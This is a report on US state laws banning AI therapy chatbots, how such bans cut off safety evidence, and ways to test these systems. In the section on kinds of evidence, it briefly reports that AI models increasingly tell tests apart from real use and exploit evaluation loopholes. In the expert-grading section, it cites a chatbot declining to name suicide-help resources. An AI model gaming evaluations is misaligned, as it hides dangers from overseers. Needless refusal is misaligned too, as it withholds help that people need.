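# Gathering safety evidence about AI uses that are banned

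## How a ban on an AI use cuts off evidence about it

On August 1, 2025, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed a law that forbids anyone to offer psychotherapy through artificial intelligence (AI) unless a licensed professional conducts it. Part of the case for the law was that nobody had shown AI therapy to be safe. Such a ban also prevents most of the use that could show whether AI therapy is safe, so the evidence tends to remain unavailable. The same problem can arise wherever a government bans an AI use until someone proves it safe. Proposals for dealing with it include testing the system where it can't hurt anyone, exempting clinical trials, allowing limited use under a regulator's supervision, studying places where the use is legal, and lifting the ban while monitoring for harm. Some people think certain uses should not be allowed even as experiments.

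### What the Illinois Act forbids

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, or Public Act 104-0054, has separate rules for companies and clinicians. No person or company may "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" therapy to the public in the state, including over the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The act defines therapy as any service to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioral health.

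Licensed professionals (psychologists, social workers, counselors and several other groups, though not physicians) may use AI within limits. They may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, detect emotions or mental states, or take part directly in "therapeutic communication" with clients. That term covers advice and treatment strategies, as well as reassurance or empathy given to a client in distress in a clinical or professional setting. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the professional reviews and approves it.

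Clinicians may still use AI for administrative support, such as scheduling, billing and routine letters, and for supplementary support, such as keeping therapy notes, finding referrals or looking for trends in anonymized data. If the supplementary work involves a recorded or transcribed session, the client must first receive written notice and give specific consent, which the client can later withdraw. The Act does not apply to religious counseling, to peer support from people with experience of mental illness or addiction, or to public self-help material that does not claim to offer therapy. The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances.

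The law is less clear about some uses. *Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health Services Under Illinois Public Act 104‐0054* (Szoke, Pridgen and Held, 2025) gives the example of a program that texts patients to ask whether they have done their therapy homework and praises them if they have. Praise makes patients more likely to do the homework, but it may also count as therapeutic communication. A tool that listens to a session and warns the therapist of possible suicide risk raises a similar doubt, since it may be detecting a mental state. Clinicians who want to avoid a penalty have reason not to use such tools, so the law may discourage uses that it doesn't clearly forbid.

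The Illinois General Assembly's *HB1806* (2025) lists Representative Bob Morgan and Senator Ram Villivalam first among the bill's sponsors. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025), the law was meant to protect patients from "unregulated and unqualified AI products", protect children who were turning to chatbots, and protect the jobs of the state's behavioral health workers. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, made the argument from lack of evidence most directly in IGPA's *Q&A with Sara Gerke on Illinois being first state to ban AI* (September 2025). She said companies were marketing chatbots as virtual therapists and no one knew how the systems were trained, whether they were safe or whether they worked.

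### How the deadlock forms

Szoke and colleagues describe people already using general chatbots such as ChatGPT for a kind of self-guided therapy, with little clinical validation. Lawmakers and campaigners then cite this lack of validation. In *Do no harm*, an opinion article calling for guardrails in Missouri, Hollister (2026) asks readers to imagine a doctor offering a treatment that had never been through careful, peer-reviewed trials.

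Once the ban takes effect, the use stops, or at least the part that companies sell as therapy. Gerke noted within weeks that some apps appeared to have left Illinois. When an app leaves, the state loses the records its use would have produced of whether clients improved, how many gave up, what they complained about, and how the system responded in a crisis. A company that cannot sell in the state also has less reason to pay for a study there.

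Research could fill the gap, but the Illinois Act makes no explicit exception for it. Szoke and colleagues warn that, on some readings of the Act, this may keep researchers from finding out whether the tools work. They also point out that the Act has no procedure for deciding that a tool is safe and effective. A later legislature may therefore find the evidence about as thin as before, and thin evidence was a reason for the ban. This is an evidentiary deadlock, in which the ban stays because evidence is missing, while also preventing people from gathering it.

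The Act stops companies from marketing AI as a therapist, but, as Gerke observed, people in Illinois can still open ChatGPT and have a conversation much like therapy. The products most likely to disappear are therefore the ones that developers built for therapy and might have tested for it. People can still use general chatbots, with no clinician involved and nobody measuring the outcome, so much of the risk remains and the state learns little from it.

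This problem stems from a wider one, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm. An earlier edition, quoted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), also said that early measures might prove unnecessary.

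A government that bans an AI use early slows the supply of evidence about whether the ban was right. The dilemma is usually described as a question of timing, which overlooks this effect. Wrongly banning a use is also harder to notice than wrongly permitting it. If a state permits AI therapy and it hurts people, some of the harm will probably surface in complaints, lawsuits or news reports, even if its cause is hard to establish among people who were already unwell. But no record lists the people who went without a banned tool that would have helped them.

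### Bans that evidence could end

A ban creates a deadlock only if evidence matters to it. A *ban pending evidence* has the stated or implied reason that safety has not been shown, so evidence could in principle end it. A *ban on principle* rests on rights or values and would stand even if the system worked well. One way to tell them apart is to ask which of the stated reasons for banning an AI therapist would still apply if several good trials had found it as safe and effective as a human one.

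A successful trial would answer Hollister's complaint about untested treatment. The purpose clause of Vermont's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (Vermont General Assembly, 2026) would also lose much of its force, because it is about safeguarding people from psychological harm, including suicide. But testimony to the Maine Legislature in support of that state's ban argued that the core tasks of therapy depend on a professional's judgment and ethical decision-making and "should not be replaced by an AI tool". A successful trial would not refute that objection. It would even strengthen Illinois's case for a ban to protect jobs, because a chatbot that worked well would threaten more of them.

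Most of these laws rest on both sorts of reason. In the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Legislation to Establish Guardrails for AI in Healthcare Signed Into Law*, the sponsors of Colorado's act cite lawsuits over deaths and a 2025 Stanford study in which language models stigmatized people with mental illness and responded badly to some common and critical conditions. Those are claims about how the systems perform, and better systems could overturn them. In the same release, Senator Kyle Mullica says that no algorithm can replace the "expertise, nuance, and connection" of human professionals. A trial could prove him wrong if he was predicting how well patients would do, but not if he meant that patients are owed a human being. Legislators can vote without settling which they mean, which makes it hard to say afterward what evidence would change their minds.

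The legal form of the bans makes them more a matter of principle than of evidence, whatever their supporters intended. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026), they rely largely on the states' power to license mental health professionals. Licensing law governs who may treat patients, and these statutes give software no way to qualify, however good its results. A state can also act before anyone is injured. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) describes a Pennsylvania suit against the chatbot company Character.AI, one of whose chatbots allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist. The state is suing under its Medical Practice Act and seeks a court order without first having to prove that any patient was harmed. A ban can be an exception if it includes a *lifting condition*, meaning a stated result or procedure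 that would end or relax it, but the Illinois Act has none.

### Which states ban AI therapy

How much evidence a ban cuts off depends on what it forbids. A ban on *use* stops the system from treating people, so researchers get no more data from treatment. A ban on *advertising* or other claims limits what a company may call its product. People can still use the product and researchers can still study it, although a company that may not call its chatbot a therapist will find it awkward to test the chatbot as one. A ban on *development* would cut off the most evidence, because nobody could build a system even to study it in a laboratory.

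*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026), a November 10 article in the trade publication Becker's Hospital Review, lists seven states with bans. Illinois and Nevada passed theirs in 2025, and the other five followed in 2026. The table orders them by effective date.

| State | In force | What the law forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada | July 1, 2025 | Claiming that an AI system is a therapist or doctor; offering one "specifically programmed" to provide mental health care; clinicians' use of AI in direct care |
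| Illinois | August 1, 2025 | Offering or advertising therapy that no licensed professional conducts; clinicians' use of AI to treat clients |
| Vermont | June 17, 2026 | Offering or advertising mental health services without a professional, except in approved studies |
| Rhode Island | June 22, 2026 | Offering or advertising therapy that no licensed professional conducts; letting AI make therapeutic decisions |
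| Tennessee | July 1, 2026 | Representing an AI system as a qualified mental health professional |
| Maine | July 29, 2026 | Offering or advertising therapy without a licensed professional; clinicians' use of AI to treat clients |
| Colorado | August 12, 2026 | AI therapy chatbots; clinicians' use of AI to communicate with clients unless the clinician takes part in real time |

Becker's Behavioral Health gives Rhode Island's date as January 1, 2027, but Manatt Health gives it as June 22, 2026. A separate Rhode Island law on companion chatbots takes effect on the later date.

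Five of the seven laws, including Illinois's, restrict the service itself. Tennessee's restricts only claims. It applies to anyone who develops or deploys a system that poses as a qualified professional, so a developer can avoid it by making sure the system doesn't do so. Nevada's law combines both types of restriction. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (2026), an AI system may communicate therapeutically with a client as long as the professional is taking part at the same time, which Illinois's law prohibits.

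Other counts differ. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, a survey on an app maker's website dated October 25, lists six states with laws aimed at AI therapy. It leaves out Colorado and Maine and includes Utah, which permits and regulates mental health chatbots. Missouri could reasonably count as an eighth state if Tennessee is on the list. According to ungovr's *Missouri* (2026), its legislature passed a larger health care bill, HB 2372, that includes a ban on advertising AI as capable of therapy or mental health diagnosis. The governor has signed the bill, according to the Missouri Governor's Office's *Governor Kehoe Signs Healthcare Legislation into Law*.

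The list would be longer still if it included every law about claims. Nebraska prohibits a chatbot from presenting itself as designed to provide professional mental health care, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health*, and Manatt Health describes similar provisions in Georgia and Idaho. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that false claims of licensed services were a common target of the companion-chatbot laws twelve states had passed by September. These longer lists are somewhat misleading about where evidence is cut off, because a law on claims still allows most of the use. The deadlock is strongest in the five states that restrict the service itself, and Vermont eases it with a *research exemption*, a clause that allows a banned use within an approved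 study.

### What kinds of evidence a ban leaves

Studies of an AI system differ in how far they expose people to it. Laboratory tests expose people least, because the system responds to invented or recorded cases and no patient receives its answers. These tests can reveal known kinds of error, such as a dangerous reply to a simulated suicidal user, but they cannot show whether real people get better. A good score is also weaker evidence than it used to be. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed.

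In a *silent trial*, the system runs on real cases, but the people making decisions don't see its output, and it affects nobody. Researchers can learn how well the system performs on the patients a clinic actually sees, but not how those patients would have reacted to its output.

A *randomized trial* exposes some participants to the AI system and gives others a comparison, such as ordinary care or a waiting list. Researchers assign participants by chance so that they can attribute differences in outcome to the system. An *institutional review board* (IRB), a committee that must approve research on people, can refuse or stop a trial. Trials are the best way to learn whether a treatment works on average, but they often enroll too few people to detect rare harms. They can also have weak *external validity*, the degree to which a finding holds for other people, places or conditions of use. For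 example, a chatbot that helps adults with mild depression in a university clinic may fail a teenager in crisis at home.

Supervised pilots test the system in ordinary practice on a limited scale. Some take place in a *regulatory sandbox*, where a regulator supervises a company's testing for a limited time and sometimes waives rules, as Utah has done for AI prescribing. A pilot can reveal practical failures that a trial protocol would have screened out. But without a comparison group, it provides little evidence about whether patients would have done as well without the AI.

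General use exposes the most people, so it is the most likely to reveal rare harms. *Post-market monitoring* collects reports and data on harm after a product is in general use. Researchers can also run an *observational study*, which examines use without assigning anyone to it. Its weakness is that people who choose a chatbot may differ from those who do not, in how ill they are or what other help they can get. Researchers can partly correct for this with *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in outcomes where a rule changed with the change over the same period where it did not.

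The Illinois Act restricts some of these methods much more than others. Laboratory tests on invented cases are still legal because they offer no therapy to the public. The legality of a silent trial in a therapist's office is doubtful, because the clause against detecting emotions or mental states makes no exception for output that nobody sees. Randomized trials of a therapy chatbot have the uncertain legal status that Szoke and colleagues describe. A pilot in which a licensed therapist lets a chatbot counsel clients is clearly illegal, even if the therapist watches every exchange and the clients consent. General use of therapy products is also illegal, so the only general use that remains is people confiding in chatbots that nobody offers as therapy.

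## Keep the ban and test without exposing anyone

The most cautious response to the deadlock is to keep the ban and make developers argue for an exception with tests in which no patient takes part. A company could run its chatbot on simulated patients, ask clinicians to grade the replies, try the system on old records and run it in a clinic with its output hidden. The ban would stay in place until the results were good enough.

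### Why developers should have to prove safety

A developer decides how to train its system, keeps the logs of what it told users, and earns the money if the system sells, while a patient knows only her own conversations. If a state allows a product until someone proves it harmful, the proof has to come from the people it hurts, who are badly placed to gather it. Some of the harm, such as suicide, is also permanent, while a company that can't launch a product this year can still launch it next year.

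Delay can also be fatal. The global median is only 13 mental health workers per 100,000 people (Weilnhammer, Hou et al., *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, 2026), and some people who find no help will die. A supporter of the ban would reply that these deaths count against the ban only if a chatbot would have prevented them, and that the developer should have to show this.

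History gives another reason not to wait for proof of harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation by calling for more evidence. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence. In 1990 Fred Singer argued that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic steps. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who helped run its campaign of denial, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues worry that calls for "evidence-based" AI policy could have the same effect, and give Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI, as one example.

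The comparison with tobacco is limited, because calls for more research helped keep cigarettes on sale but help keep AI therapy banned where a state has already banned it. The tactic benefits whoever is content with the current rule, and in Illinois that may include the therapists whose jobs the Act was meant to protect. Unless someone says in advance what evidence would be enough, demands for proof of safety can go on as long as demands for proof of harm.

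Casper and colleagues do not argue for bans either. They distinguish *substantive regulation*, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from *process regulation*, which limits how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. But they see it as a reason to pass process rules now, because those rules produce the missing information and usually cost developers much less. A ban on AI therapy is a substantive rule, so their argument supports it less than it might seem to.

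A state could keep a ban and still gather safety evidence. Casper and colleagues list fifteen goals for process regulation, some of which, such as monitoring after release, would produce little evidence while a product is off the market. But the state could still require internal and independent risk assessments from any developer that wants the ban relaxed, and could publish them. Publication is important because, as Casper and colleagues point out, lawyers commonly advise companies not to put known dangers in writing, since an opposing lawyer might find them. If disclosure is voluntary, a developer can run a dozen tests and show the legislature only the most favorable result.

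### Simulated patients

In the simplest test, a researcher sends the chatbot a fixed message and checks the reply. Most of the early work on mental health used short exchanges of this kind. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) recounts that the Stanford research Colorado's sponsors cited, by Jared Moore and colleagues, also found chatbots encouraging users' delusions. But a chatbot can give a good first answer and go wrong ten messages later, so newer tests simulate a whole conversation. One language model plays the patient, the chatbot under test responds, and a third model scores the transcript.

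Weilnhammer and colleagues created 30 simulated patients by combining five conditions, including depression, psychosis and mania, with six things a user might want, such as reassurance or help with a risky plan. Each patient talked to nine chatbots three times, for 810 conversations in total. A model played each patient, with instructions to make the chatbot fail. Each conversation ended when the chatbot failed or after ten exchanges. A scoring model then rated how concerning the chatbot's behavior was, from 1 to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02, close to the best possible score of 1. GPT-5 was next with 3.02, and Grok 4 did worst. Newer versions were generally safer than older ones, except in the Grok family.

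Concerning behavior increased as conversations went on, most steeply with the patients who had mania or psychosis. Often the chatbot's behavior would have been kind in another setting. Agreeing with someone's feelings, for example, may comfort a person who is sad but can strengthen a delusion. A test that checks only for forbidden content would miss this behavior.

*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test, is more encouraging. It ran 33 models in 125 configurations through the same 200 cases, which involved suicide, self-harm, domestic violence, substance misuse or no risk. Conversations lasted up to 20 turns, and the risk could emerge gradually. Configurations scored from 52 to 96 out of 100 on a combined measure of how well they handled risk. Nearly all did well on clinical judgment, with an average of 99.8. They differed more in whether they asked the questions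 that reveal how serious a danger is. The average there was 79.9, and the lowest score was 22.1.

Vowels and colleagues also found that instructions to behave like a therapist lowered the combined risk score in 37 of 61 matched comparisons, and extra reasoning lowered it in 21 of 30. A test result therefore applies only to the model version, instructions and settings tested. If a state relaxed its ban for a system that passed, it would need to require a new test whenever the company changed any of these.

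Models also have to respond well once they recognize a crisis. For *DistressBench* (2026), licensed clinicians and crisis counselors wrote 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, with a scoring guide for each. Researchers tested 25 leading models on them. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognizing the crisis, it still missed at least one step the clinicians had asked for, such as naming a particular crisis service.

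All these findings depend on how closely the simulated patients resemble real ones. Vowels and colleagues compared their simulated conversations with 50 real ones and found that the language overlapped substantially. But the studies that supplied the real conversations had not let users at risk continue, so the comparison covered only patients with no risk, and nobody checked the simulated suicidal patients against real suicidal people. This precaution protected participants in the earlier studies but left a gap in the evidence for this one, much as a ban does.

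Other checks on realism had mixed results. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, had clinicians rate simulated users on a scale from 1 to 5. The median was 4 for how the users presented their problems and 3 for how they communicated. The researchers had designed some users to be open about suicidal thoughts and others to be guarded, but the clinicians' ratings of openness matched the intended level only 36.5% of the time. People who hide their intentions are the hardest to help, so a test needs to simulate them realistically.

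Simulated users may also make a system look better than it is. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 real people with 31 simulators on 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and showed too little frustration or ambiguity, and AI systems succeeded more often with them than with people. The tasks did not include therapy, where the gap could be wider because patients' reluctance and confusion are often part of the problem.

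The law and research ethics rules are minor obstacles here. The Illinois Act does not restrict tests on invented patients, though Tennessee's law, which covers developers, might be a problem if the test version claimed to be a licensed professional. Bentley and colleagues' study did not count as research on human subjects, because the data were synthetic and the clinicians rated them as part of their jobs.

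### Expert grading of replies

In expert grading, clinicians score the chatbot's replies against a written guide, preferably without knowing which system wrote them. Researchers then report how often the replies were safe and how often the graders agreed. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) summarizes a 2025 study by the research organization RAND that compared three chatbots' answers to questions about suicide at different levels of risk. The chatbots were largely consistent on questions of very high or very low risk but varied more on those in between. Some were too cautious. ChatGPT, for example, would not directly answer a question about the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. Graders who counted only harmful answers would have scored that refusal as safe.

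Clinicians don't always agree, which limits what their grading can prove. Bentley and colleagues had six clinicians grade 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians per conversation. Their reliability was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That is above the usual minimum of 0.70, but the most common disagreement was between "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm", the two ends of the grading scale. In Vowels and colleagues' study, pairs of clinicians gave the same rating for the severity of suicide risk 65.7% of the time.

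Researchers increasingly use a language model as the grader, because clinicians can't read thousands of transcripts. Vowels and colleagues' automated grader matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items, while individual clinicians matched each other on 89.4%. Automated grading is cheap and consistent, but if the clinicians' scoring guide is wrong about what helps a suicidal person, the grader will repeat the mistake every time. A state that made expert approval a condition for lifting its ban would have to choose a scoring guide, and that choice could determine which systems pass.

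Grading replies to real clients is legally riskier than grading replies to invented clients, because someone first has to put the real client's words into the system.

### Replay on past records

Real records solve part of the realism problem, and the most direct way to use them is to audit conversations a chatbot has already had. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 randomly selected conversations from users of Ash, a mental health chatbot. Four of the paper's six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. A language model flagged 800 of the conversations for possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Ash's separate safety classifier had already caught 456 of these. Clinicians reviewed the rest and confirmed 80 cases of risk that the classifier had missed. The chatbot had still supplied crisis resources in 77 of those cases, but not in the other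 three, which all involved self-harm without suicidal intent.

The records contained things that a test designer would be unlikely to invent. One user made up a code of shapes and colors for self-harm and degrees of suicidal intent. When the user later referred only to the code, the safety classifier did not react. Stamatis and colleagues conclude that simulated tests may misestimate how safe a system is in practice. They also found that some older tests had become too easy, with every model scoring near 100%.

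However, the audit measured whether users received crisis resources, not whether they used them or got better. The method also needs conversations with past users, and Ash had 20,000 to examine because people were free to use it. A state with a ban can study records from before the ban or from elsewhere, but it can't produce new ones.

Researchers can also test a new system on the records of patients whom humans treated. This works well when the task is to predict something from a record, such as whether a patient will return to the hospital, because researchers can compare the prediction with what happened. It works badly for a conversation, because the client in the transcript was answering the human therapist. Once the chatbot gives a different reply from the therapist's, the client's next line no longer fits.

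*AI as an intervention* recommends *off-policy evaluation*, a statistical method that uses records of past decisions to estimate what would have happened if the system had decided instead. Suppose clinicians referred a quarter of a certain group of patients to a specialist, and the system would have referred all of them. The analyst counts each referred patient's outcome four times, so that it also stands for three similar patients who were not referred. The estimate is sound only if the records include whatever guided the clinicians' choices, and if clinicians sometimes chose what the system would choose. The second condition is plausible for referrals but hopeless for a therapy chatbot's replies, because almost no past therapist will have said exactly what the chatbot would say.

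Replay may conflict with the Illinois Act's consent rule for recorded sessions, since clients in old recordings are unlikely to have consented to a use nobody had thought of. A replay in which a system has to recognize depression in a client's words may also break the rule against clinicians letting AI "detect emotions or mental states". A university researcher who doesn't treat clients would have a better argument that the rule doesn't apply.

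### Silent trials

Silent trials run the system on new cases as they arrive, rather than on old records, and keep its output hidden. Researchers freeze the system beforehand, as *STEP* (2026) describes, so they can't adjust it to fit the results. These trials can reveal practical problems that tests on old records miss, such as data that arrive late or a system that raises too many alarms.

*Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* (Campanella, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) tested a system called EAGLE at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. EAGLE examines images of lung tumors and predicts whether they carry a mutation in the EGFR gene, because the mutation determines which drug a patient should get first. Hospitals usually check for it with a rapid chemical test, which uses up some of the small tissue sample, and then with full genetic sequencing. The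 researchers wanted to know whether EAGLE could replace some of the rapid tests.

From May to August 2024, the researchers ran EAGLE on 197 new samples while patients received their usual care, then compared its predictions with the sequencing results. EAGLE's *area under the curve* was 0.890. This is the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen sample with the mutation than to one without it, so 0.5 would be guesswork and 1 would be perfect. It had scored 0.896 on similar samples from before the trial, so its accuracy held up on cases that arose after the researchers finished the model. Depending on how cautiously they set it, EAGLE would have replaced between 18% and 43% of the rapid tests with no loss of accuracy. Its results took a median of 44 minutes, compared with about two days for the rapid test.

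Campanella and colleagues say that a further trial is needed, in which doctors act on EAGLE's predictions, to learn how it affects decisions and patients. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 studies published from 2015 to 2025. Most reported accuracy measures, but relatively few discussed how people would interact with the system. There were no formal guidelines for running such trials.

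EAGLE had two advantages that an AI therapist would lack. Sequencing gave a reliable answer to compare with its predictions, and a prediction can be right or wrong even if nobody reads it. Researchers could have a chatbot draft a reply to everything a client says in therapy and compare each draft with the therapist's reply. This would measure agreement with the therapist, whose reply may not have been the best one. The client would never see the drafts, so there would be no effect to measure.

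A silent trial would suit a narrower tool much better, such as one that listens to therapy sessions and estimates suicide risk. Researchers could compare its warnings with the therapist's assessment and with what later happened to the client. They would need to decide beforehand whether to tell anyone if the hidden output indicated that a client was in immediate danger, since the trial would no longer be silent for that client if the therapist were told. The rule against detecting mental states is a direct obstacle to this trial. To allow evidence to be gathered without exposing anyone, a legislature could exempt output that no clinician or client sees. This exemption would not let AI treat anyone.

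### What happens after the reply

Tests that don't expose anyone to a system can show whether it does something dangerous for almost any reader, such as giving out suicide methods or overlooking an explicit threat. They can also show whether a new version is better or worse than the last. Silent trials can show whether a prediction stays accurate on a clinic's own patients and whether the system runs reliably there. Poor results are good grounds for rejecting a product without exposing real patients to it, for example if a chatbot encourages a simulated patient to stop taking medication.

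None of these methods can measure how people respond. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) describes a study of AI guidance for clinicians in sixteen Kenyan primary care clinics. The guidance agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, but the AI made harmful recommendations in 7.8% of encounters. Clinicians fully or partly adopted the harmful advice in 59% of those cases, although follow-up found no resulting harm to patients. A silent trial could have measured how often the AI made harmful recommendations, but not how often clinicians adopted them, because the clinicians would not have seen the advice.

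Even practical faults can escape the earlier tests. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that Penda Health, which runs clinics in Kenya, had a silent mode for its AI assistant. When clinicians started using the assistant openly, observers who followed them at work found that slow computer systems often kept its advice from arriving in time, which testing before the launch had not revealed.

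Testing without exposing anyone leaves unanswered most of what a patient would want to know about a therapy chatbot. Someone might feel better after talking to it, or might put off seeing a doctor because it seemed to be enough. A lonely user might come to depend on it. Vowels and colleagues did not measure whether people sought help or whether their symptoms changed, and say that doing so requires studying a service in use. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), which tested chatbots on simulated users with delusions, says the same about measuring whether a chatbot's replies would make psychosis worse.

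An AI therapist must therefore pass these tests to be shown safe, but passing them isn't enough. If a state says it will lift its ban once developers prove that patients benefit, but permits only tests without patients, no developer can meet the condition. Supporters of the ban can avoid this by accepting good results as a reason to allow a study with real participants. If they would refuse that study no matter how good the results were, they object for some reason other than missing evidence.

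## Allow randomized trials under a research exemption

Doctors routinely test new drugs on volunteers before the drugs can legally be sold. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether to approve a drug for sale based largely on the results of these trials. Congress strengthened this system in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in countries that had allowed its sale. The new law required companies to prove with well-controlled studies that a drug worked, and generally required researchers to get participants' consent.

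A research exemption would apply the same arrangement to AI therapy. The public ban would remain, but an approved study could give a chatbot to consenting adults, compare them with people who didn't have it, and keep staff on hand in case something went wrong. Such a study could measure things that simulated patients and silent trials cannot, such as whether depressed people get better. It would expose perhaps a few hundred people, who would all know the treatment was experimental. People who confide in a general chatbot at home don't get that warning or supervision.

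The comparison with drugs is weaker for funding. Drug companies pay for trials because a good result lets them sell the drug, but AI companies would have no such incentive under a ban that sets no conditions for lifting it.

### What federal rules require of a device trial

Software can be a medical device under federal law if its maker intends it to treat a disease. That includes a chatbot intended to treat depression, but usually not one for general wellness. Companies can't ordinarily distribute a device that the FDA has not authorized, but an *investigational device exemption* lets them supply it for a study.

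The level of oversight depends on the study's risk. If the device could seriously endanger participants' health, safety or welfare, the study needs approval from both the FDA and an IRB. For a less risky device, the IRB's approval is enough, and the sponsor follows a shorter set of rules on consent, labeling, monitoring and records. The sponsor makes the first judgment about risk, the IRB can disagree, and the FDA can overrule both. A therapy chatbot could reasonably fall into either category, because it isn't physically invasive but a bad reply to a suicidal person could contribute to a death.

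The IRB has to find that the risks are reasonable given the likely benefits and the knowledge the study should produce. Participants must learn what the study involves, what the alternatives are, and that they can leave without penalty. If the device causes an unexpected serious harm, the sponsor has ten working days to report it to the FDA and the IRB. If the sponsor concludes that the harm shows an unreasonable risk, it must stop the affected part of the study within five working days. While the device is being studied, the sponsor may not promote it as safe or effective, or charge participants more than it needs to recover its costs. Many riskier trials also have a data and safety monitoring board, an independent group that reviews the results during the trial and can recommend ending it early.

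### Whether federal permission overrides a state ban

An investigational device exemption lifts federal restrictions but doesn't expressly lift state ones. A company could still argue that federal law overrides the state's ban. Congress has barred states from imposing requirements on a device's safety or effectiveness that differ from or add to federal ones, and some federal appeals courts have used this rule to block state-law injury claims over investigational devices. A state that forbids a study the FDA has approved is arguably adding such a requirement.

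The state would have a good answer. The FDA's regulations on this subject leave states free to license the healing professions, and the AI therapy bans rely largely on that power, as Becker's Behavioral Health noted. The company's argument is also weaker for a lower-risk study, which the FDA may never have looked at, and it fails if the chatbot isn't a device. The general federal rules on research ethics don't help the company either, because they leave in place any state law that gives participants more protection.

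A university's lawyers are unlikely to let a study go ahead based on such an argument, because Illinois can penalize every violation. Researchers who want to run a trial in a state with a ban therefore need an exemption in the state's own law.

### How the states' exemptions differ

Vermont, Colorado, Rhode Island and Maine each exempt some research from their bans. Illinois does not, although a bill introduced there in 2026 would have created an exemption.

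| State | Whose approval the study needs | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Vermont | An IRB or a privacy board | The study must accord with a federal rule on medical privacy |
| Colorado | An IRB registered with the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) | Research purposes only; no therapy outside the research setting |
| Rhode Island | A healthcare facility's IRB | The study must follow federal rules on consent or removing identities |
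| Maine | The project must be "approved" | Use solely within the research project |
| Illinois (bill only) | A federally registered IRB with relevant expertise | Academic medical centers only; AI only alongside a licensed professional |

Vermont's exemption may not work as its drafters intended. The Vermont General Assembly exempted services that are part of a study approved by an IRB or a privacy board under a federal rule, 45 C.F.R. § 164.512(i)(1)(i). That provision belongs to the privacy rule under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. It covers the use of people's health information for research without their authorization, not the approval of trials (eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations). A hospital may release the information if an IRB or a privacy board has approved a waiver, which requires finding that the research poses no more than a minimal risk to privacy and could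 not practicably be done without the waiver. Guidance from the HHS Office for Civil Rights (2002) gives research on records as an example.

Researchers running a chatbot trial would normally ask each participant to sign a consent form, which can include permission to use health information, so they would not need a waiver. They might not qualify for one either, because they can't easily claim that asking for consent is impracticable when they are already doing it. Read literally, Vermont's exemption therefore covers studies of old records but not the trials that most need it.

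A court might read the citation more loosely, as only identifying the kinds of board that can approve a study. That would allow the trials, but a privacy board may not be qualified to judge their safety. Its members need the competence to judge a study's effect on "privacy rights and related interests", but none of them has to know anything about suicide risk. Federal rules would still require an IRB for a device trial or a federally funded study. A privately funded study of a chatbot that isn't a device might need only the privacy board's approval.

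The uncertainty creates a legal risk because private parties as well as the attorney general can enforce Vermont's ban. A participant who had a bad experience could sue and argue that the exemption never applied. The legislature could solve the problem by citing 45 C.F.R. Part 46, the main federal rules for research on people. It will have an occasion to do so when the state's Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council reports on how to regulate mental health professionals' use of AI, which it must do by January 15, 2027.

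Colorado's exemption is clearer. The signed act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Restrictions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Relating to Psychotherapy Services*, restricts licensed professionals' use of AI and forbids everyone else to represent an AI system as providing psychotherapy. It has a research clause for each group, and both clauses allow people to develop, test or evaluate a system under an IRB's oversight. In ordinary practice, the act requires a professional to join the conversation in real time. Neither research clause requires this, so a Colorado study could test a chatbot that works alone. A company can run the study without a university or a hospital.

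Two phrases could still keep companies from using the exemption. The testing must be "solely for research purposes", but a company that hopes to sell its chatbot also has a commercial purpose. The system must also not be "offered to consumers" or used for psychotherapy "outside of the research setting". If the last phrase applies only to psychotherapy, the exemption would not cover any chatbot a company already sells, even as a wellness app. Reading the phrase as applying to both conditions would avoid this odd result.

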